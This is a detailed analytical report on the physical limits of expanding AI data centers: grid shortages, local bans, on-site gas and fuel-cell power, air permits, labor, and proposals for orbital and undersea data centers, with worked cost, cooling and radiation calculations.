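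Grid operators also have little spare capacity, which is the supply they can rely on minus peak demand and a safety reserve. PJM, which runs a large grid in the Midwest and the eastern states, fell about 6.5 gigawatts short in its auction for 2027–28 supply, leaving it with a reserve of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027.

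Wind, solar and batteries add less to reliable capacity than their size suggests, because grid operators count only what a source contributes when the grid is under strain. Solar farms all produce at about the same hours, so each new one helps less in the evening. The country is adding more than 20 gigawatts of solar and 20 of batteries a year, but only about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity from all sources. Data centers have to share that capacity with factories and other new customers.

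New gas plants will do little to ease the power shortage before 2028. Turbines and the transformers that connect a plant to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a plant that used to take two years to complete now takes at least four. Many planned plants never open, and the grid operator PJM has lost about 24 gigawatts of projects with signed connection agreements since 2020. Developers also complain that a utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later change the date to 2029, usually without paying a penalty.

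### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data center measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure to require extra review of industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned data centers outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. All seven measures in Illinois went against the industry. Nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet and 83 percent in Chouteau Township opposed local AI data centers (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). A community in Wisconsin will require a public vote on any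 development costing over $450 million. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

Some of these votes, including Joliet's, were only advisory, and a count of measures doesn't show how many gigawatts they block. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had dismissed earlier bans because those bans covered places where almost nobody was building. Maine nearly adopted a statewide ban before the governor vetoed it, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Knuhtsen and colleagues also found that developers who meet resistance usually move to a town with less opposition.

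Ohio is a harder case for that argument. It has more than 200 data centers and ranks fifth among the states in new projects. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. A developer can get around a ban in Piqua by building elsewhere in Ohio, but a statewide ban would stop large projects.

### Why buyers can pay for costlier power

Dylan Patel answers Musk with an argument about cost. Dwarkesh Patel and the Dutch bank Rabobank both put electricity at only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning and running a data center. In Dylan Patel's example, doubling the price of power raises the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

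His estimate of ten cents is on the low side. If each H100 accounts for 1.7 kilowatts, it implies a power price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rabobank puts grid power for data centers at 9 to 9.5 cents, and doubling that would add about 16 cents an hour per H100. But buyers who leave the grid don't have to pay double. Rabobank estimates that behind-the-meter power, generated at the data center itself, costs 10 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so switching would add between 1 and 13 cents an hour.

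The upfront cost is also small beside the cost of the chips. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a plant that can run a one-gigawatt data center without the grid costs about $5 billion, a tenth of the cost of the data center itself, and that a leading AI company could earn this back from 20 days of sales. This is a best case, since it assumes $100 billion of revenue a year from one gigawatt at a gross margin above 90 percent. A company that rents out the same gigawatt for $10 to $13 billion a year would need about five or six months to take in $5 billion, and would have to spend most of that on chips. A year's delay would still cost that company more than the plant.

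AI companies also tolerate more interruptions than they used to, so they need fewer backup generators. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999 percent of the time, but many of Meta's new AI sites aim for 99 percent and have no backup generators.

These economics have already changed what companies buy. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. Much less is running, and Holbrook and colleagues expect such plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American data center capacity by the end of 2026.

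### Ways to generate power on site

| Option | Cost | Delivery | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | About $1,500 per kilowatt | 4 to 6 years | Three main turbine makers, perhaps 60 gigawatts a year for all customers |
| Smaller turbines and piston engines | Up to about $3,500 per kilowatt | Buyers are asking for 2027–28 | One engine maker, INNIO, plans 10 gigawatts a year by 2030 |
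| Fuel cells | Somewhat more than combined-cycle | As little as 90 days | At least 3.8 gigawatts on order for AI |
| Solar with batteries | Chinese cells cost $0.25 to $0.30 per watt before tariffs; batteries and land are extra | Depends on land and permits | Running at 12 megawatts; none yet at a gigawatt |
| New nuclear | Roughly $15,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle in Georgia | Over a decade at Vogtle | Little before the 2030s |

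**Gas turbines** burn gas to spin a shaft. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it is the most efficient type but the slowest to build. Smaller turbines, some of them adapted jet engines, waste more fuel but arrive sooner.

**Piston engines** work like the engines in trucks and ships, and each supplies between 0.5 and 20 megawatts. They don't need the cast blades that Musk calls the bottleneck, and utilities rarely compete for them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can produce over 2.1 gigawatts for servers that need 1.4, which leaves a margin for cooling and repairs. The number of manufacturers with large data center orders for engines and other equipment has grown from 12 to 22 in a year.

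**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit far less of the pollution that air permits regulate. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells on order. Nobody has yet run them at a scale of several gigawatts, and they still need a gas pipeline.

**Solar panels with batteries** need no fuel or pipeline. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, enough to meet Meta's standard. A gigawatt version would need a lot of land and storage.

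Nuclear power is mainly an option where a plant already exists. Amazon plans to put 1.2 gigawatts of data centers beside the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, reaching full capacity by 2032. This would secure power for Amazon without adding any to the grid.

Patel also thinks the existing grid could supply more power. Operators build for the hottest days of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. He estimates that data centers could use another 20 percent of the American grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries or rarely used gas plants covered those peaks. He admits the regulation would be difficult, and his own firm's analysts don't expect flexible data centers to spread widely in the near term.

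### Air permits

A company that leaves the grid no longer has to wait for a connection but usually needs an air permit. American regulators look at how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A plant with small turbines or engines generally needs a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the review can add years. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a plant with good pollution controls that emits 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour:

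259,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.1 grams = 227 metric tons, or 250 US tons

The limit therefore allows only about a quarter of a gigawatt. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails federal standards, the limit is 25 tons, which allows about 26 megawatts.

Developers look for states with easier rules. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved 41 permanent turbines. A lawsuit in federal court is challenging the permit exemption.

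Such a plan went badly at Project Jupiter, Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in New Mexico. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate gas plants, each with planned emissions just under the 250-ton limit. One could have emitted 521 tons at full power, but the developer promised to keep it to 248.9. The state doubted it could enforce a cap so close to the limit, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would cut emissions by about 92 percent. The state's supreme court paused the new permit process in August.

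The campus also lacks gas. Its pipeline was due in August 2026, but by then the builder had no approved route. In June, SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029. By September it expected first gas in the spring of 2027, with several hurdles left. Forecasts for the whole industry should have wide margins of error, since specialists who follow this project closely changed their estimate so much in three months.

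On-site power can also reduce public opposition by easing worries that data centers will raise everybody's utility bills, but it can increase opposition by putting a gas plant next to people who voted against pollution.

### Labor and stability

Patel calls labor a "humongous" constraint. The 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. SemiAnalysis estimates that data center construction will have 288,000 fewer workers than it needs in 2027.

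Companies can reduce the labor shortage by assembling power and cooling equipment in factories. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that moving the electrical and mechanical work there cuts labor on site by about 63 percent and electricians' hours by 85 percent. The choice of generator also affects which workers a project needs. Large steam plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Piston engines avoid that need but require electricians, who are also needed for the data center.

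A plant without a grid connection must also handle sudden changes in demand, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together during training. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. Fuel cells also need storage to handle these swings. Project Jupiter may require about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors, which release stored electricity very quickly. The largest comparable installation so far has 58 megawatts.

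### Are chips waiting for power?

In 2026 the evidence points mostly to a shortage of chips, with power delays at particular sites. Fortune reported that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, might sit empty for years waiting for electricity. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a much broader claim from Bloomberg that about half of the American data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

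Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that figure. It comes from a count that found only 5 of the 12 gigawatts due that year under construction. Their satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites that the big technology companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for leased ones. They say most of the canceled projects had never ordered equipment. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but the high price of memory also suggests that chips are scarcer than power.

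The shortage could move to power in 2027. On August 29, Musk wrote that about 15 gigawatts of the AI compute produced in 2027 could not be turned on before the year ended, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). He blamed transformers, wiring, chillers and networking as well as the supply of electricity. The estimate behind his figure, given in Wallstreetcn's *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, is that factories would make chips for 45 to 50 gigawatts, while data centers would be ready for 28 to 40. The gap could be from 5 to 22 gigawatts.

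Part of the gap would exist even with unlimited power, because chips take time to get from the factory into a working data center. If chip output grows by 40 to 50 percent a year, a three-month lag accounts for about 4 gigawatts of the gap and a six-month lag for about 8. The rest would be a shortage of places to plug chips in.

Most of the shortfall would be in North America, which would receive 33 to 35 gigawatts of chips but have room for only 17 to 23. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies only slightly more room. If new demand grows smoothly from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, the United States would add about 30 in 2027, of which roughly 24 would be for the servers themselves. If the chip estimate is right, American buyers would have to send some chips abroad or leave them unused for a few months. Patel notes that data centers are being built faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia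 and India.

Buyers can still pay to move up the queue for power. Holbrook and colleagues report that one buyer took over another customer's place in line for a turbine at 16 percent above the contract price, or 46 percent with all costs included. Some sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a data center to use them in. Buyers have no similar way to get more high-bandwidth memory than the factories can make.

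That flexibility has limits. Patel expects on-site generation to supply hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade, so the capacity of such data centers would have to grow from 3 gigawatts to a hundred times that in about four years. Musk's terawatt a year is several times larger still, and at that scale land, permits and public consent could matter more than the price of turbines.

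## The view that AI computing should move to orbit

Elon Musk proposes building AI data centers in space to avoid scarce power and slow permits on Earth. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that orbit would become the cheapest location for AI computing in two or three years, which means by January 2029 at the latest. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, is a detailed outside assessment of that prediction.

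An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries AI processors and powers them with sunlight. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies that plan to build one, five of them American.

### The case for orbit

The main attraction of orbit is steady sunlight. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night, so it almost never enters Earth's shadow. The bulge at Earth's equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns once a year, which keeps the orbit facing the Sun in every season.

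Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Its own inputs support this. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, and the panel can use it about 95 percent of the time. Manufacturers rate panels on the ground at 1,000 watts per square meter, and a good site averages 28 to 32 percent of that:

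1,361 × 0.95 = about 1,290 watts in orbit

1,000 × 0.28 to 0.32 = 280 to 320 watts on the ground

A solar panel in orbit produces 4 to 4.6 times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. Google's researchers give a figure of up to eight, but they compare orbit with a panel at middle latitudes rather than at the sunnier sites where a large solar farm would be built. A satellite in constant sunlight also needs very few batteries, while an all-solar data center on the ground has to store energy for nights and cloudy days. Forethought estimates that batteries make up 69 percent of the cost of such a data center's power supply.

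Data centers in orbit also avoid the wait for a grid connection, the air permit and the town vote. SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio transmissions, on January 30, 2026, and had approval for up to a million satellites by November 25. Together they would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026).

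SpaceX still needs permission to launch. Regulators have approved about 145 flights a year of Starship, the large rocket it is developing, and Forethought estimates that these flights would carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year. At that rate, launching 120 gigawatts would take 240 years. Forethought thinks the current administration will probably raise the cap, but a hundredfold increase could provoke opposition.

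Google's long-term argument for orbital computing is scale. The Sun's power output is more than 100 trillion times humanity's total electricity production, and Google's researchers think the dawn-dusk band alone has room for terawatts of computing. In its application, SpaceX called its system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole output of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

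Security is a secondary argument for orbit, because nobody can walk into a satellite and copy a model. But hackers could still attack the ground stations, and a satellite is easy to find and hard to defend against a missile. Orbit therefore suits an owner who is more worried about theft than about destruction.

### Google's formation

Google announced Project Suncatcher, its design for AI computing in orbit, in November 2025. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes fleets of satellites that carry TPUs, Google's own AI processors, and exchange data by laser. The satellites would fly very close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so only a short link can carry data as fast as training requires.

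The example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, at an altitude of about 650 kilometers. The satellites form a square grid in a single orbital plane, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart.

The satellites stay in formation mainly because of gravity. All 81 follow orbits around Earth that differ slightly in shape but have long axes of equal length. The length of the long axis determines how long a lap takes, so the satellites all return to their starting positions in the grid at the same moment. During each lap, a satellite at the edge moves around the center of the grid on a small ellipse, twice as long in the direction of flight as it is high. The cluster stretches and returns to shape twice per lap but stays within its 1-kilometer sphere.

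If Earth were a perfect sphere without an atmosphere, the satellites could hold this pattern without fuel. Earth's equatorial bulge distorts the pattern a little. Google's researchers found that they could offset most of the distortion by changing the proportions of the small ellipses from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. A satellite 1 kilometer from the center would then have to correct its speed by less than 3 meters per second over a year, which takes little fuel. Air drag, which slows some satellites more than others, adds to the correction needed.

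These results come from simulations, and no existing constellation flies so many satellites so close together. Google said in 2025 that it would launch two prototypes with Planet, a satellite imaging company, by early 2027.

### SpaceX's satellite

SpaceX presented its first satellite design, AI1, in June 2026 and named the planned constellation Starmind. According to SpaceX's *Starmind*, AI1 is 70 meters wide and 20 meters tall, and supplies its processors with 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average, roughly what one rack of AI chips uses. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* reports that Musk later raised the peak to 250 kilowatts, enough for a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips, but SpaceX's page lists 150.

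*SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief said in September that the first satellites would launch in 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) says the first one with Rubin chips will launch in late 2027. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to produce thousands of the satellites, starting as soon as late 2027.

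The FCC license requires much less. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, and notes that the FCC did not require a bond that SpaceX would lose if it missed a deadline. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the license. The late deadlines are weak evidence about SpaceX's plans, since even a company that plans to launch in 2027 has no reason to ask for stricter ones.

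### Starcloud's station

The startup Starcloud wants to build one large structure. Rockets would carry up computing modules of about 40 megawatts each, which would dock to a central spine connected to a huge solar array. Cables could link the modules, so the chips would not depend on lasers to communicate.

Google's researchers rejected this approach because people or robots would have to assemble the station in space, and because such a large structure would be heavy and slow to dodge debris. Forethought also found Starcloud's published costs too optimistic.

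Of the three designs, Starcloud's is the best suited to training because a run would need the fewest separate units, but it is also the furthest from existing technology. The cluster of 100,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days draws 170 megawatts on the ground. Starcloud could match that with four or five modules. SpaceX would need about 1,400 satellites at their average power, or somewhat fewer if cooling in orbit takes less energy. Google has not fixed the size of its satellites, but if each had the power of an AI1, a cluster of 81 would have 9.7 megawatts and the run would need 17 or 18 clusters.

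### Getting rid of heat

Critics often name cooling as the reason orbital data centers cannot work. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law says how much a surface radiates:

watts per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

The temperature is in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, and emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. A flat panel radiates from both sides. At 40°C, or 313 kelvins, with an emissivity of 0.9:

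2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 313^4 = about 980 watts per square meter

150,000 ÷ 980 = about 153 square meters

AI1 would therefore need about 150 square meters of radiator at peak power, before counting the heat that the panel absorbs. Forethought assumes a white paint that has an emissivity of 0.92 and absorbs 9 percent of sunlight. It subtracts 137 watts per square meter for direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from Earth and heat radiated by Earth, which leaves 866 watts per square meter.

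The subtraction is slightly too small because Forethought's formula also applies the 9 percent to Earth's warmth. That warmth arrives as infrared, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. With the correction, the panel sheds about 820 watts per square meter, so AI1 needs about 183 square meters. Turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun could reduce that area.

The radiators need only about a third of the area of the satellite's solar cells. Cells that convert 20 percent of sunlight yield about 270 watts per square meter, so AI1 needs about 550 square meters of them to generate 150 kilowatts. Hotter radiators could be smaller, since a panel at 80°C sheds 1,485 watts per square meter, according to Forethought. But chips automatically slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so Forethought puts the practical limit for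 radiator temperature at 40 to 60°C.

A radiator's weight is a harder problem than its area. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. They run much colder than a data center's would, and their designers had little commercial reason to make them light.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Weight for 150 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 | 11.5 metric tons |
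| NASA carbon-composite panels, tested on the ground | About 90 | 1.7 metric tons |
| Forethought's cautious design, at 20°C | 175 | 0.86 metric tons |
| Forethought's lighter design, at 40°C | 360 | 0.42 metric tons |

SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies that the whole satellite weighs between 1.7 and 2.1 tons. Radiators like the space station's would alone weigh at least five times as much. Even NASA's panels would make up most or all of the satellite's weight.

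In Forethought's lighter estimates, the best solar array weighs about 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt, or 1 ton for AI1's average power. With 0.42 tons of radiators, that leaves at most 0.7 tons for the processors, body, thrusters and lasers. In Forethought's cautious estimates, the array and radiators weigh about 3 tons, more than the entire satellite. Forethought makes the array about 50 percent larger than necessary at launch to allow for wear, so SpaceX might save weight by letting its solar power decline with age. The 70 kilowatts per ton still looks like a target that depends on several parts being lighter than anything yet flown at this scale.

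Musk has called the discussion of radiators "bizarre", since SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites. That experience is relevant, but Google's researchers estimate that a recent Starlink internet satellite generates about 28 kilowatts. AI1 would have to shed about five times that much heat at its peak, most of it from a single rack.

Dylan Patel's objection concerns that concentration of heat. A chip that gives off about a watt per square millimeter needs a radiator more than 1,000 times its area. When chips are scarce, a company may want to run them at twice the power, even for the small gain in performance that Patel expects. On the ground, it can buy more electricity and better liquid cooling, but in orbit it would have to launch twice as many solar panels and radiators for each chip.

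An orbital operator would probably run its chips at lower power, giving up some performance to save weight. This would make sense if power were the scarce resource, but while chips are scarce, the operator would get less from each chip than a competitor on the ground would.

### Radiation and bit errors

In orbit, fast particles build up charge in a chip's insulating layers over the years until the chip fails. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

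Google tested both effects on its Trillium TPU by aiming a proton beam at a working chip at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran memory tests, calculations and a language-model workload. The researchers expect a chip in their orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 in a five-year mission. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.

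The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the mission dose. One chip received 15,000 rads, 20 times the mission dose, without permanent failure. Lasting damage therefore seems manageable at that altitude, although the sample was very small.

Bit errors were more frequent. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once every 17 rads, or about nine times a year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that this would spoil one answer in 3 million if the chip gave one answer a second, and consider the rate probably acceptable for inference. They leave open how the errors would affect training.

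The numbers look worse for training, because one calculation depends on every chip. For a run on 100,000 such chips:

100,000 × 150 ÷ 17 = about 880,000 silent errors a year, or 100 an hour

A flipped bit often changes a number only slightly, and averaging the gradients over many chips shrinks the error further. But a flip in a number's exponent can multiply the number by an enormous factor. Gradient synchronization would then spread the error to every copy of the model, and the next checkpoint could save the damage, so restarting from that checkpoint would not help. Software can reject extremely large values, but moderate errors are harder to catch.

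The memory also had errors that it could detect but not repair, about one every 44 rads, and these stopped the test. In orbit, 100,000 chips would have about 39 such errors an hour. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, which is equivalent to about two an hour for 100,000 chips. A training run in orbit might therefore stop some 20 times as often, unless its software could recover without restarting every chip. This comparison is only a rough guide because it involves different chips and assumes that errors in a strong beam predict those in orbit.

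Forethought is more optimistic and does not expect bit errors to be a problem. It estimates 0.01 to 0.1 unrepairable errors per processor a year, but Google's measurement implies about 3.4. Forethought cites the same measurement as one error in 10 million inferences, or about three a year at one inference a second. Stronger error correction could close much of the gap but would use extra memory.

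### Debris and crowding

Radiation also limits how high the satellites can fly. By Forethought's figures, the yearly dose behind the same shielding rises from 150 rads at 550 kilometers to between 1,000 and 2,000 rads at 800 kilometers. Memory like Google's would begin to malfunction within one or two years at that height.

The FCC allows SpaceX to use six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. Canales notes that nearly all of SpaceX's planned satellites would be above 600 kilometers, but the FCC has accepted the company's debris plan only below that height. Thin air drags a dead satellite down within years at low altitudes, but a satellite near 1,000 kilometers can stay up for centuries. SpaceX asked to leave some dead satellites in higher orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC postponed a decision.

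Lower orbits would reduce both the radiation and the debris problem, but they would leave less space for a million satellites. Higher orbits would require heavier shielding. Forethought estimates that a 20-millimeter shell would cost $200,000 with launch at $500 per kilogram, which implies a weight of 400 kilograms, about a fifth of an AI1's.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites have operated for about 27,000 satellite-years with no confirmed failures from debris, by Forethought's count. That record is still statistically compatible with a risk of about one in 9,000 per satellite per year, which would mean about 110 losses a year among a million satellites. AI1 is also a much larger target than a Starlink satellite.

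Orbital traffic would also grow. Starlink satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, or 35 to 40 each. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one every second. The true rate would probably be higher, because the number of possible encounters grows faster than the number of satellites. SpaceX could limit encounters within its own fleet by flying the satellites in orderly lanes. The worst outcome is a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions until a band of orbits becomes unusable. Forethought doubts that crowding will stop orbital computing but expects operators to need better traffic control and eventually ways to remove debris.

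If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to dispose of 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. Those that burn up would leave aluminum oxide in the upper atmosphere, where it may harm the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminum oxide as current satellite plans would. The American Astronomical Society objects that the constellation would damage astronomy. According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

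### What has run in orbit

Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The next month, the company announced that it had used the chip to train a language model in orbit on the works of Shakespeare, with nanoGPT, a small teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It also ran Gemma, an open model that Google had trained on the ground. The model Starcloud trained was tiny enough for one chip, so training it did not require synchronizing gradients with other chips. At the speed Meta achieved in 2024, a single H100 would take about 7,900 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

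The 12 satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which is inference rather than training. When the satellites launched in May 2025, their builders said they had a combined speed of 5 × 10^15 operations per second, about the same as two or three H100s at 8-bit precision. Running continuously at that speed, they would take more than 600 years to complete the 10^26-operation training run.

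Heat already limits computing on smaller Chinese satellites. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took measurements on the satellite BUPT-1 and found that temperature and energy supply limited how much it could compute. In another test, overheating interrupted a model that interprets images, so the software had to save its progress and resume later. They argue that training software assumes steady power and uninterrupted links, which satellites lack. This criticism applies less to Suncatcher, whose satellites would have near-constant sunlight and the same neighbors throughout each orbit.

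The first AI1 would be a large step up from these experiments, since it would have to cool a full rack of modern chips for months. It could show how often such chips fail in orbit and whether SpaceX's lightweight radiators work. Google plans to use its two prototypes to test a machine learning task shared over a laser link, which a single satellite cannot do.

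## The case for data centers under and on the sea

Data centers at sea have some of the advantages of data centers in orbit without the rocket launch. Few people live nearby, there is plenty of room, and wind, waves or tides can supply electricity on site. Engineers have designed floating platforms and sealed vessels that rest on the seabed.

The main argument for putting data centers under or on the sea is cooling. Many data centers on land chill water with refrigeration machines or let it evaporate. At sea, pumps can push cold seawater through a radiator behind the servers, which takes much less energy and no fresh water. Supporters add that answers would reach users quickly, because more than half the world's population lives within 120 miles of a coast. They also say that computers may last longer in a sealed vessel that nobody enters.

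### Project Natick

Microsoft tested these ideas in Project Natick. After a 105-day trial in the Pacific in 2015, the company lowered a steel vessel the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in spring 2018. Microsoft says the vessel lay 117 feet down, held 864 servers in dry nitrogen, and drew power from a local grid that runs on wind and solar energy. Marine crews raised it in July 2020.

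DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* puts the number of submerged servers at 855 and the trial at 25 months and eight days. Six of them failed, against 8 of the 135 that Microsoft had kept in a normal data center on land:

6 ÷ 855 = 0.7 percent

8 ÷ 135 = 5.9 percent

The failure rate under water was therefore about one-eighth of the rate on land. The benefit is probably real, but with only 14 failures in all, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a twenty-fourth.

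Microsoft's researchers thought the main reasons were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump the equipment. Steady temperatures may also have helped. A company could reproduce these conditions on land by sealing a room and filling it with nitrogen, so the result supports unstaffed data centers more than undersea ones.

Microsoft has since stopped building undersea data centers. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD that the project had worked but that she had no undersea data centers under construction. The company gave no reason. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) cites outside analyses that point to environmental permits and the wish to upgrade equipment faster. Slow upgrades are a serious problem for AI in particular, because Microsoft planned to replace the servers in such a vessel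 about once every five years, and Nvidia releases several generations of chips in that time.

### China's undersea data centers

The Chinese company HiCloud, also called Hailanyun, sank a pilot data center module off the island of Hainan in December 2022 and commercial modules in November 2023, according to Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool*.

Its newer site, planned for 24 megawatts, is about 10 kilometers off Shanghai, beside the wind farm that supplies it. The part in operation has 2.3 megawatts and consists of one undersea module, two power cables and a control center on shore, as Zhang (2026) reported in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. It started up in February 2026 and entered full commercial operation in May. News reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first'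 offshore wind-powered underwater data center*, often describe the full 24 megawatts as already working.

The module weighs 1,950 metric tons, stands in 10 meters of water and has four floors of server racks, according to 观察者网's *关乎算力基建的关键领域，中国专利占全球样本的80%* (2026). The next modules are each meant to supply 5 to 7 megawatts. The budget for the full 24 megawatts is 1.6 billion yuan (about $228 million), or $9.5 million per megawatt. That is close to the 2025 data center average of $10.7 million, but HiCloud has built only a tenth of the capacity so far.

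According to the Shanghai government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025), the project is designed to get more than 95 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. This is easier for a small data center than for a large one. Ben Cutler, who led Natick, said that a wind farm would probably produce enough power for an undersea vessel even in light winds. A data center that needed the wind farm's full capacity would often run short.

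The five-year computing plan that China's Guangdong province published in November 2026 supports exploring the construction of undersea data centers on the western side of the Pearl River estuary, according to 钛媒体's *广东：支持珠江口西岸都市圈地区探索海底数据中心建设*.

### How much seawater cooling can save

HiCloud has claimed savings of 22.8 percent and of at least 30 percent of the electricity that a data center on land would use. Both depend on which data center one compares it with. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The Shanghai developers report a PUE of 1.15, in offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts 'World's First' Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026). A saving of 22.8 percent then implies a comparison with a rather inefficient site:

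1.15 ÷ (1 − 0.228) = 1.49

New data centers on land do better, even in hot, humid climates. China Mobile's latest one in Haikou, Hainan, has a calculated PUE of 1.295, according to 王, 周 and 时 (2026), in *海南自贸港国际数据中心二期交付 年可节电约3500万度*. The saving compared with that site is 11 percent.

Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026), saying that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data center but would take only a tenth under the sea. A well-run site on land already uses only 7 to 10 percent of its electricity for cooling.

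Suppose that seawater cooled such a site for nothing. Electricity makes up 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of a data center, so the most the owner could save is:

0.07 × 0.10 = 0.7 percent of total cost

0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5 percent of total cost

The owner would also avoid buying chillers, but would need a pressure-proof vessel and undersea cables. Reliability matters more than these equipment costs. If the chips sat idle for four more days a year than on land, the lost output would cancel a 1 percent saving.

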